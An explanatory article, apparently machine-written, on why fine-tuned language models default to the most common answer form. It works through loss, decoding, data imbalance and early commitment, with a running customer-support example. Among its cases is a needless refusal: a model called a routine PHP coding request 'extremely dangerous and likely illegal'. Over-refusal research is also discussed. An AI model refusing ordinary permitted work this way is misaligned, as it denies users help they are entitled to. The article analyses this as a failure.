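# When fine-tuned language models default to the most common form of answer: detection and correction

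## What a default form is and how fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning trains a general-purpose language model further for a particular job, usually on a few thousand or more example answers. The model learns facts and tone from these examples, and it also learns the usual form of a response, including its length, its parts, and whether it gives an answer at all. If most of the examples share one form, the model may use that form for nearly every input, including inputs that call for a different one.

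Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a clear example of answers that stop early. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) reformatted 1,500 logical reasoning questions to resemble the data-extraction exercises in Tülu 3's training data, adding headings such as "Context:". The expected answer to those exercises is just yes or no. The reformatted questions didn't specify an answer format, but Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, hardly changed.

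The same researchers built a tool that searches for such failures. It found a stock refusal by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The user had asked for a function in the programming language PHP, purchaseVoucher, that would work like an existing one, getInvoiceList, and the model called this routine request "extremely dangerous and likely illegal".

An answer can also look complete but omit a required step. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked models for step-by-step procedures, including one for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. The reference procedure includes a 30-day wait in which the other owners may offer to buy the share. One model wrote the requested five steps, all sensible, but left out the wait between notifying the owners and signing the sale.

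Each of these answers takes a form that is common in training and suits other inputs, but is wrong for this one. One-word replies suit extraction exercises, refusals suit dangerous requests, and many sales need no waiting period. The evidence linking these answers to training is uneven. Tülu 3's training data are public and contain the yes-or-no exercises. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's data, and Chang and colleagues did not trace the missing wait to any source, so frequency in training is a plausible guess at the cause in those two cases.

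Missing parts seem to be by far the most common of these faults today. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), omissions outnumbered errors in 29 of 30 models. During the diagnostic work-up, the models left out a required decision 33.4% of the time and made a wrong one 0.3% of the time. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, shows a similar pattern. Of the required items that models failed, 60.2% were absent and 0.7% were incorrect. Neither result shows why the parts were missing, and a model can also leave out a step because it never learned it. Outright refusals have become rare, at least on medical questions, where *HealMed* (2026) found rates between 0 and 0.44% in four commercial models. The Sonnet refusal came from a tool designed to find failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often refusals happen.

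### Tokens, loss and decoding

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes the basic loop, in which the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far and repeats this to produce an answer. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token that stops generation, so an answer's length depends on where the model picks that token over the others.

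A model that has only gone through its initial training on bulk text is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, continues that training on instructions paired with good answers, and keeps the same objective of predicting the next token. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For an answer of *T* tokens it is

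$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token that the example answer has at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave it in view of everything before it, the user's instruction included. The logarithm is the natural one.

Suppose the next token in the example answer is "restart", and the model gives it a probability of 0.20. The loss at that position is −log 0.20, or about 1.61. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "restart" more probable in this context and other tokens correspondingly less probable. At a probability of 0.50 the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.95 only 0.05. The same conversion works for a whole run. *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) translates a loss of 2.3 into a typical probability of about 0.10 for the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 into about 0.165.

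This formula has no term for the answer as a whole, such as whether it is complete. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) points out that the token that ends the answer appears once per example, and supervised fine-tuning gives it the same weight as any other token, even a comma.

Too many end tokens in the training data can be enough to harm a model's answers. *BackPlay* (2026) describes the problem in LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens across a text instead of writing from left to right as most models do. LLaDA's fine-tuning recipe pads every example to a fixed length with end tokens. If most answers are short, the padding outweighs the text, so the model learns to predict the end token with high probability and its answers stop too soon.

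A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoding rule then picks one. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines the simplest rule, greedy decoding, as always taking the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then over 100 runs greedy decoding picks the likelier token 100 times, while sampling picks it about 60 times. Many systems fall between the two, using a "temperature" setting to sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw.

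Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first stage of training after the base model, and *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course summarizes its purpose as teaching the format. Two other kinds of training often follow.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, either directly or through a reward model, which is a second model trained on such pairs to score answers.

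In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For instance, Chang and colleagues rewarded models for writing procedures in which a judge model found no failure serious enough to keep the procedure from achieving its goal.

### Response forms and their components

The *response form* is the make-up of an answer apart from its wording, including which parts it has, how long it is, and whether it is a refusal. A *component* is a part of an answer, such as a step, field, warning or finding, that an input may or may not require and that a tester can score separately. The 30-day wait is a component. That example also shows that form is more than length, since the model gave exactly the number of steps requested.

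The *default form* is the form of response a model gives when it does not adapt to the input. It is usually the most common form in the training data. A model collapses onto the default when it gives this form always or nearly always, including where it is wrong.

Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, found something similar in models that write reports on chest CT scans. Most abnormalities are absent from any given scan, so the training reports consist largely of sentences describing normal findings. One model, CT-CHAT, produced the same stock report of a normal scan for 28.9% of the test cases, while the corresponding share in the real reports was 0.8%. The four existing models in the comparison mentioned the rarest quarter of abnormalities in only 0 to 8.8% of the cases where they were present.

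A *rare form* is a response form that some inputs require but few training examples show. Long answers used to be the standard example. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) cites an estimate that answers above 2,000 words made up 0.1% of the data for fine-tuning chat models. *LongWriter* (2024) fine-tuned the same starting model separately on answers capped at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. The resulting models produced answers of at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively.

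Machine learning models tend to do well on groups with plenty of data and poorly on groups with little, and this problem is older than language models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes it for machine learning in general. The scarce groups in its examples are kinds of cases, such as fraud or a rare disease, rather than forms of answer. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) comes closer to the problem of form. It notes that instruction data overrepresent popular tasks and that models overfit to the task structures most common in that data.

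### Low variety and missing ability

Two other failures look similar from outside and call for different remedies.

Low variety, or mode collapse, means that a model's answers to the same prompt resemble one another more than they should. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures it as the chance that two independent answers to a prompt match, divided by the same chance in the target data. If the target data contain four greetings in equal proportion, two draws from the data match a quarter of the time. A model that uses only two of those greetings, equally often, produces a match half the time, which gives a ratio of 2 even though each greeting it writes is good.

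With a default form, the individual answer is wrong, and this ratio may not reflect that. For example, every acceptable answer to a prompt might contain a warning that the model always leaves out. If we compare answers only by whether they contain the warning, any two acceptable answers match, and so do any two of the model's. The ratio is therefore 1, which is a perfect score for variety.

The two faults can still occur together. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes lost variety partly to small, curated training sets, which lead models to overfit to dominant patterns and neglect the rest. This overfitting could also produce a default form. The CT models have both faults, with text that is repetitive and leaves out findings.

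Inability is the other lookalike. A model that cannot produce the right content will also leave it out, and no change to its habits of form will help. The distinction is easier to see if one splits the probability of an answer in two, as Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, do:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *c* is the opening of the answer and *y* is the rest. The first factor is the probability that the model opens with *c*, and the second is the probability that it continues with *y* after that opening. The opening often determines the form of the rest of the answer. A *form decision* is the token or few tokens at which an answer commits to one form, such as the first words of a refusal or the end-of-sequence token.

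Wang and colleagues then set the first factor by hand. Olmo-3-7B, a base model, solved 42% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. When they supplied the first two tokens of each answer, a full stop with line breaks and then "Okay", and let the model write the rest, it solved 78% with no change to its parameters. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%. That training had raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65, but beyond the first two tokens the two versions made similar predictions from the same preceding text. Extra length alone does not explain the gain, because some other openings led to answers that were twice as long but scored worse than those with no fixed opening.

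So most of the ability was already present, but the model seldom began its answer in the way that brought it out. This result comes from base models working on mathematics and code, and other missing warnings or steps may not be as easy to bring out. The CT study also indicates, in a very different setting, that information available to a model can fail to reach its output. A simple classifier using the same kind of image features as the report-writing models scored between 0.385 and 0.512 on detecting abnormalities (where 1 is perfect), depending on the image encoder. Models trained end to end to write reports scored between 0.184 and 0.193, whichever encoder they used.

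### A running example

The calculations in later sections use an invented example. A software company fine-tunes a support assistant on 10,000 answers written by its staff. Every answer restates the problem, names the likely cause, gives the fix and links to a help page. These four parts are enough for most problems, because the customer can see immediately whether the fix worked. But some fixes change things the customer can't see, such as a backup schedule. Those answers need a fifth part, a verification step that explains how to check the result.

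| Form | Components | Training answers | Test cases that require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form | Problem, cause, fix, link | 9,000 | 900 |
| Full form | Problem, cause, fix, link, verification step | 1,000 | 100 |

The staff included the verification step in the 1,000 answers that needed it and left it out of the 9,000 that didn't. The customer's message always contains enough information to tell which kind of problem it is. The verification step comes last, right after the link, so the form depends on whether the answer ends at the link or continues. The short form is the obvious candidate for a default, since the full form makes up only a tenth of the data. The company tests the assistant on 1,000 new messages with the same 9-to-1 split.

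## How uneven training data becomes a fixed default

Under greedy decoding, the support assistant may never add a verification step, even though one in ten of its training answers includes one. Four mechanisms can cause this, separately or together: the ratio of the forms in the training data, the variety of wording within each form, the small share of the loss that falls on the choice of form, and the influence of an answer's opening on the rest.

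### Prior odds

Before anyone looks at a customer's message, the training counts put the odds of the full form against the short form at 1,000 to 9,000, or 1 to 9. The message then supplies evidence, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{full}\mid m)}{P(\text{short}\mid m)}=\frac{P(m\mid \text{full})}{P(m\mid \text{short})}\times\frac{1}{9}$$

Here *m* is the evidence the model has picked up from the message. The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how often such evidence occurs in messages that need the full form divided by how often it occurs in messages that need the short form. If the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, it assigns these odds to the two forms when it chooses between them. Greedy decoding picks the more likely token at that point, so the assistant adds the verification step only when the likelihood ratio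 exceeds 9.

The model may have learned to use only some of the evidence in a message. Inputs that lack the evidence altogether need a different remedy. Suppose the model relies only on the word "scheduled", which appears in 60% of the messages that need the full form and 10% of those that need the short form. With 1,000 full-form examples and 9,000 short-form ones, the word appears in 600 of the former and 900 of the latter, so a message that contains it has a 40% probability of needing the full form (600 out of 1,500). Among messages without the word, the counts are 400 and 8,100, and the probability is 4.7%.

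Both probabilities are below one half, so the assistant always stops at the link, even when the probability of continuing is 40%. Sampling behaves differently, as the expected results on the 1,000 test messages show.

| | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Full-form cases that get the step (of 100) | 0 | 26 |
| Short-form cases that get the step (of 900) | 0 | 74 |
| Answers in the right form (of 1,000) | 900 | 852 |

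Sampling adds the step to 100 answers in all, which matches the rate in the training data. But the step is unnecessary in about three quarters of those answers, so sampling replaces a fixed default with scattered errors. Lowering the temperature brings the default back, because a temperature of *T* raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/*T*. For a message with the cue, the chance of a verification step falls from 40% at a temperature of 1 to 31% at 0.5 and 12% at 0.2.

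Greedy decoding minimizes the number of wrong forms here, because most messages with the cue need the short form and adding the step to all of them would create more errors than it removed. But the two errors rarely do equal harm. If a missing verification step does three times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the assistant should add the step whenever the probability that it is needed exceeds 25%, and 40% is well above that. Weighting the training examples can move the threshold to reflect the difference in harm.

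The same cue can also produce the opposite behavior in a different data mix. With three short answers for every full one, the probability of the step would be 67%, and greedy decoding would add it every time the cue appeared. With 99 short answers for every full one, the probability would be 6%. Better evidence can change the behavior just as abruptly. If the model learned a second, independent cue with a ratio of 3, messages with both cues would have a combined ratio of 18, which gives a probability of 67% in the original mix. The assistant would then switch from never adding the step for these messages to always adding it.

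All this assumes a well-fitted model, and the training loss does reward a good fit. If a share *q* of the training answers in some situation continue with the step, and the model gives the step a probability *p*, the average loss at that position is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The cross-entropy loss is smallest when *p*, the model's probability for a form, equals *q*, that form's share of the training data. With *q* at 0.40, the loss is 0.67 if *p* is also 0.40, and 1.23 if *p* is 0.05. So training doesn't drive the probability of a rare form to zero, and the final drop to zero happens in decoding.

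Some evidence suggests that real models come close to this ideal. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, even though their training only scores individual tokens. An answer that makes up 70% of a model's samples is right about 70% of the time. The finding covers base models answering open-ended questions, and a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples may fit less well.

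Real data can be much more lopsided than the support example. *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors* (2025) fine-tuned a model to predict which of 37 things a smartphone user would do. Sixteen common behaviors made up over 97% of the data, and the average common behavior occurred about 42 times as often as the average rare one. By the arithmetic above, the evidence would have to favor a typical rare behavior by more than 42 to 1 before greedy decoding chose it over a typical common one. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 on the common behaviors but did poorly on the rare ones. This model predicted labels, but the same problem applies to generating text because, as *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (2025) points out, choosing the next token is also classification, with the whole vocabulary as the classes.

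### Concentrated wording

In the support example, the default wins because it has more than half the probability. A default can also win with less than half if its wording hardly varies.

Suppose a model has a 70% probability of answering a harmless request and a 30% probability of refusing it. Its refusals all begin with the token "I", while its answers are split among "To" (20%), "First" (15%), "You" (15%) and various rarer openings (20% in total). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, which here is "I", so the model refuses every time, whereas with sampling it would refuse 30% of the time.

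In general, if the answers divide evenly among *k* openings and the refusal has a single opening with probability *r*, the refusal wins when

$$r>\frac{1-r}{k},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad r>\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If an answer could begin in four equally likely ways besides a refusal, the refusal becomes the most likely opening once its probability exceeds 20%. With 19 such alternatives, it only has to exceed 5%. A stock reply therefore needs less probability to become the default when an answer could begin in more ways.

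First-token probabilities from Llama-3 8B Instruct show this difference in concentration. *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and evaluating dialogue systems, reports that "I" had an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the leading token was "Here", with only 0.26. As a rough illustration, if the model mixed these two patterns on a borderline request, "I" would become more likely than "Here" once the refusing pattern made up a little over 21% of the mixture. The true figure would vary by request, and "I" can also open a helpful answer.

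Stock refusals are also easy to measure because there are few of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of needless refusals, estimates a model's probability of refusing by adding up the probabilities of a short list of openings, such as "I cannot" and "I'm not able". Useful answers can begin in too many ways for anyone to write a similar list.

Concentration can also build up over a whole answer, and machine translation is the classic example. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each additional token lowers it. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this fact to find the most likely translation of each sentence in an English–German test set, dropping any partial translation once it became less likely than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the 2,169 sentences, the most likely translation was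 empty, containing only the end token.

Yet greedy decoding never produced an empty translation in their tests, and neither did beam search when it kept ten partial translations at a time. The end token was not the most likely first token, but it was more probable than any complete translation, whose probability had shrunk with every word.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, give typical numbers for a German–English model. Each token of a correct translation adds about −0.40 to the log-probability, so a 20-word translation has a log-probability of −8.0, or a probability of about 1 in 3,000. The empty translation has a log-probability of −8.94, or a probability of about 1 in 7,600. The correct translation is more probable in this case, but a 23-word translation at the same rate would come to −9.2, making it less probable than the empty one.

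Label smoothing, a common training method, lets an empty translation outscore a full one at a shorter length. It sets the correct token's target probability somewhat below 1 and spreads the remainder over the vocabulary. With smoothing, the 20-word translation's score falls to −10.2, below the empty translation's −9.41.

The training data in that study contained no empty translations. Shi and colleagues traced part of the problem to the end token, which closes every sentence regardless of length. Because the token is so common, the model gives it some probability even at the first position, where it never appeared in training. When they used a different end token for each sentence length, the share of empty German–English translations under a very wide beam search fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. So a form that never occurs in training can still gain probability because its tokens are frequent elsewhere.

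*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfect model could do this. Suppose *n* good answers are equally likely, and a share ε of the training data consists of *m* equally likely bad outputs. Each bad output is more likely than any good answer when ε exceeds *m*/(*m* + *n*). With ten bad outputs and 20 good translations of a simple sentence, the threshold is one third. With ten bad outputs and 2<sup>100</sup> good abstracts for a scientific paper, it is about 8 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. If one training example in a trillion were bad, the most likely abstract would be a bad output, although sampling would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion tries.

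They also searched for the likeliest outputs of real models. The likeliest response from LLaMA-7B, a base model, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, the share was 16%, and for another 46 prompts the likeliest response was a placeholder meaning "no output". Most of the prompts for which LLaMA's likeliest response was not empty asked for a fact with one correct answer. This fits the explanation, since such answers can vary little.

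These whole-text results matter for systems that search widely or rank finished answers by total probability. Greedy decoding and sampling avoid this problem, but greedy decoding can still default to the most common form when probability is concentrated on one first token, as it is with stock refusals.

### Dilution

The calculations for the support assistant assume that the model has fitted the form decision well. It may not have, because that decision makes up a tiny part of the training loss.

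Suppose a short-form answer has 150 tokens and a full-form answer has 200, counting the end token. The 10,000 training answers then contain 1.55 million tokens. One token in each answer determines its form, so these tokens make up 0.65% of the total. The 1,000 tokens where an answer continues to a verification step make up 0.065%.

A model that has learned only the overall frequency gives the verification step a probability of 0.10 whatever the message says. Its loss is 2.30 at each of the 1,000 decisions where the step follows and 0.11 at each of the other 9,000, which averages 0.325 per decision. With about 155 tokens per answer, that comes to 0.002 per token. If the model learned to make the decision perfectly, its average loss per token might fall from 1.000 to 0.998. Slightly better predictions of ordinary words could easily reduce the loss by more.

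*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, "gradient dilution", in preference training on structured records. The better and worse versions of a record share almost all their text and differ in only a few tokens, so the training signal spreads over brackets and field names that don't affect which version is right.

Dilution slows learning, but it doesn't by itself move the ideal optimum. If every token has the same weight, the form decision's loss is multiplied by a small constant and is still smallest when *p* equals *q*. With enough capacity and training, the model would reach the same probabilities as it would without dilution. But fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data, and by then the model may not have learned a decision that affects the loss by only 0.002.

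The size of the delay is hard to predict. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) cautions that a token's effect on the model's parameters isn't directly proportional to its weight in the loss. AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, scales each update using a running record of past gradients. A token with a hundredth of the weight could therefore have more or less than a hundredth of the effect.

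An experiment with AI agents suggests that models learn the deciding tokens less well when training weights all tokens equally. In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated stock phrases from task-specific tokens. They paired a small sample of answers with the wrong questions, trained a model on the mismatched pairs, and checked which tokens became easier to predict. They treated these tokens as boilerplate because they fitted any question. Giving more weight to the other tokens raised Llama 3 8B's average score on four tests of tool use and planning from 52.5 to 59.3.

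That gain came from emphasizing reasoning, but the same method could misclassify a decision about form. Training on mismatched support answers would still teach a model that a tenth of them contain a verification step. If the model had previously given the step a probability of 1%, the method would label the step's opening as boilerplate because it had become easier to predict.

#### How averaging treats long and short answers

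We have so far given every token the same weight, but a token's weight depends on how the training code averages the loss over a batch, the group of examples used for one update. Token averaging sums the loss over all answer tokens in the batch and divides by the number of tokens. Per-answer averaging takes the mean loss within each answer, then averages those means across answers.

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) covers both with one formula. For answers of *n<sub>i</sub>* tokens, with a loss of ℓ<sub>i,t</sub> at token *t* of answer *i*,

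$$L=\sum_i \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\ell_{i,t}$$

Setting α to 1 gives token averaging and setting it to 0 gives per-answer averaging. The model's developers used ½ for their longest texts, so that an answer's total weight grows with the square root of its length.

Averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch gives long answers most of the weight. If a batch contains one answer of 10,000 tokens and ten of 100 tokens, the long answer supplies 91% of the tokens. Averaging within each answer first gives all eleven answers equal weight, but each token of a short answer counts for more than each token of a long one. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each token of a four-token answer gets a weight of 0.25 and each token of a seven-token answer gets 0.14.

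This difference changes the odds at the form decision. Under per-answer averaging, the decision has a weight of 1/150 in a short support answer and 1/200 in a full one, so the 9,000 short answers and 1,000 full ones act like a 12-to-1 mix.

| Averaging | Effective odds, short to full | Probability of the step when the cue appears |
|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens (α = 1) | 9 to 1 | 40% |
| Square root (α = ½) | 10.4 to 1 | 37% |
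| Per answer (α = 0) | 12 to 1 | 33% |

Per-answer averaging therefore moves the optimum toward the short form. The effect is modest here because the two forms have similar lengths. It would be much larger in a dataset with equal numbers of one-word answers, which take two tokens including the end token, and worked answers of 200 tokens. If the first token determines the form, per-answer averaging gives that token 100 times as much weight in the one-word answers as in the worked ones. For a question with no cue either way, the ideal probability of a worked answer would be about 1%, even though half of the training answers are worked.

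Token averaging can also harm short answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a large open model from NVIDIA, found that a single stage of fine-tuning markedly hurt performance on tasks with long inputs and short outputs. Adding a second stage with per-answer averaging restored performance, but that stage also included more long texts, so the averaging may not explain the whole recovery. *MusTBench* (2026) made a similar choice when fine-tuning a model on questions about music. Because some answers were single letters and others were long descriptions, it averaged within each answer and then gave every question type equal weight.

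A team can also use per-answer averaging by accident. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into smaller pieces and combines the results. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common bug in which the code averages within each piece and then averages those averages. With one answer per piece, this is exactly per-answer averaging. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports a related fault, which its developers avoided by switching to a summed loss. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library's training tool can now divide the loss by the number of predicted tokens across all the pieces, but custom loss functions must include that count.

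Even correct token averaging is not perfectly neutral. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) shows that random answer lengths change the expected training target, because a long answer increases the token count that divides its own batch's loss. For the support data, the effective odds would be about 9.4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1 in batches of eight, and 12 to 1 in batches of one.

### Early commitment

A choice of form near the start of an answer affects everything that follows. Almost every training answer that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't" continues as a refusal. Once decoding has picked those words, a refusal becomes by far the most likely continuation, even if its probability was only 30% before the first token. The support assistant's choice comes late in the answer, but it constrains the text after it just as strongly.

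Refusals are the best-studied case. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens. Much of the difference between a model that refuses and one that complies therefore lies in how the answer begins.

The opening is also where fine-tuned models have the fewest options. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Twelve equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 12, while one token at 95% and another at 5% give about 1.2. Instruction and preference training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and at the beginning of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Other openings then have so little probability that sampling seldom produces them.

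The number of options usually shrinks further as the text goes on. Yang and colleagues found this in base models too, so fine-tuning isn't the only cause. When they gave a base model a short opening in the style of a fine-tuned one, its branching factor also dropped quickly. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly steers the model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains. That agrees with Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which two supplied tokens brought out a base model's ability in mathematics. Unexpected text in the middle of an answer widened the options again for a while, so the narrowing can be reversed.

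Even the layout of a prompt can make a model commit early to one kind of answer. Chat models receive each conversation in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared prompts in the full template with plain instructions and tracked the spread of next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens. The template narrowed the spread from early on. When the researchers asked for a random news story 1,024 times, templated prompts produced mostly science stories, while plain prompts produced stories on many topics. The stories from templated prompts also varied less in length.

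They then tried to loosen this habit by fine-tuning a model on data in which a third of the examples had no template, but variety increased only marginally. They mainly measured variety, not whether an answer had the required parts, so the study shows how strongly a familiar format can narrow a model's output but not how often that output has the wrong form.

Models that reason before answering have more opportunity to depart from a default. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. In all four models they tested, answers from the same chain agreed more on whether to refuse than answers from different chains did. The decision therefore depended on the reasoning as well as the prompt.

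To find where in the reasoning the outcome was determined, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut each chain of thought off after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually.

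Different training may spread the decision over more of the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the original model at each position. The probabilities differed greatly throughout the answer on safety prompts but stayed close on general prompts. This comparison shows where the probabilities changed, but it doesn't test whether a different opening would still have changed the outcome.

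## Whether more training data removes the default

The company with the support assistant could have its staff write more answers without changing the training code. There is good evidence that more data brings a model closer to the data's distribution, but also that further training on the wrong data makes a default harder to remove.

### The case for more data

The strongest argument for collecting more data comes from Skobelev and colleagues, who proved that a model close enough to its training distribution must also have about the right variety. They call the chance that two answers match, already familiar from their variety ratio, the collision probability. If answer *a* has probability *p*(*a*), the collision probability *C*(*p*) is the sum of *p*(*a*)² over all answers. With *p* as the distribution behind the training data and *q* as the model's distribution, the theorem is

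$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence equals the model's expected cross-entropy loss minus the lowest loss any model could reach, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If more data and successful training bring the loss near its minimum, the gap in variety has to close too.

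For support messages that contain the word "scheduled", a model that gives the verification step a probability of 5% instead of 40% has a loss of 1.23, compared with a minimum of 0.67, as calculated earlier, so the divergence is 0.56. By the theorem, the collision probabilities can then differ by at most 0.75, and they actually differ by 0.39. If more training cut the divergence to 0.01, they could differ by at most 0.10.

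A model that adds the step 60% of the time has the same collision probability as one that adds it 40% of the time, so matching the correct collision probability doesn't guarantee that a model uses each form at the right rate. But Pinsker's inequality, a standard result used in the proof, also limits the error in the probability of any single form to √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.01, the model's probability of adding the step would be within about 7 percentage points of the correct 40%.

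Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on three opinion surveys, training under 1% of each model's parameters. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question with lettered options, and the training answer was a real respondent's choice. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two real respondents' answers for three of the models, based on the median over questions and groups. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. One survey had 18,270 combinations of question and group, so the models must have generalized across them.

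The answers themselves also became more accurate. With the full datasets, the median total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any set of answers) fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11.

Training on small datasets sometimes made the default worse. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started with a ratio of 0.99 on one survey, rose to 2.22 with small datasets, and returned to 0.99 with larger ones. Chance variation between small samples can cause this. Suppose two answers are equally common in the population, but a model trained on one small sample gives them 90% and 10% of the time, and a model trained on another does the reverse. Averaged together, the two models give the correct proportions, but two answers from the same model match 82% of the time instead of 50%.

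The researchers also fine-tuned the models on accepted solutions to programming problems and measured how similar the programs' structures were. On the same problems, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning and from 0.92 to 1.00 afterward. Fine-tuning therefore corrected too much variety as well as too little.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the training data have the distribution you want. If the company's staff had left out half the verification steps that customers needed, training on more of their answers would teach the assistant to leave out half of them too.

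Correct data may not be enough either. When a model predicts survey responses, the goal is to reproduce the spread of answers, so giving an option a 40% probability can be exactly right. But a support message has one correct form of answer, and if the assistant gives the step a 40% probability, greedy decoding leaves it out every time. More data help here only if the assistant learns to use more of the evidence in each message.

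Long answers also weaken the guarantee, because divergence adds up over an answer's tokens. In the dilution example, a model that learned only the overall frequency of the step had a divergence of about 0.002 per token. For a message that needs the step, however, the choice of form alone contributes 2.30. The square root of that is 1.52, and two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that message. Skobelev and colleagues note the same limitation for their programs, which can be hundreds of tokens long.

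The argument applies to training that imitates examples. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead favor high-scoring answers, so their ideal result can differ from the data's distribution no matter how much data there is.

### The case for changing the training

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately trained models on one-sided answers to questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question had two reasonable answers, one for each end of one of six cultural values. Within each supervised run, the training answers all came from the same end. The researchers trained each model 12 times, once toward each end of each value.

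They then tested the models on new questions in three ways. First, they used a neutral prompt to see which answer the model gave by default. Second, they told the model to answer from one side and then from the other, and counted the question as steerable only if the model complied both times. Third, in a recognition test, they described each side and asked the model which answer matched it. These are the averages for Llama 3.1.

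| Test | Before training | After one-sided training | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions toward both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability fell early in training. It was 27% after 48 updates, each on a single question, and 0.7% after 1,314. Later updates repeated earlier questions, so the experiment shows the effect of more training better than the effect of more distinct examples. The default also spread to topics that were not in the training data, reaching 99% on questions about work and family.

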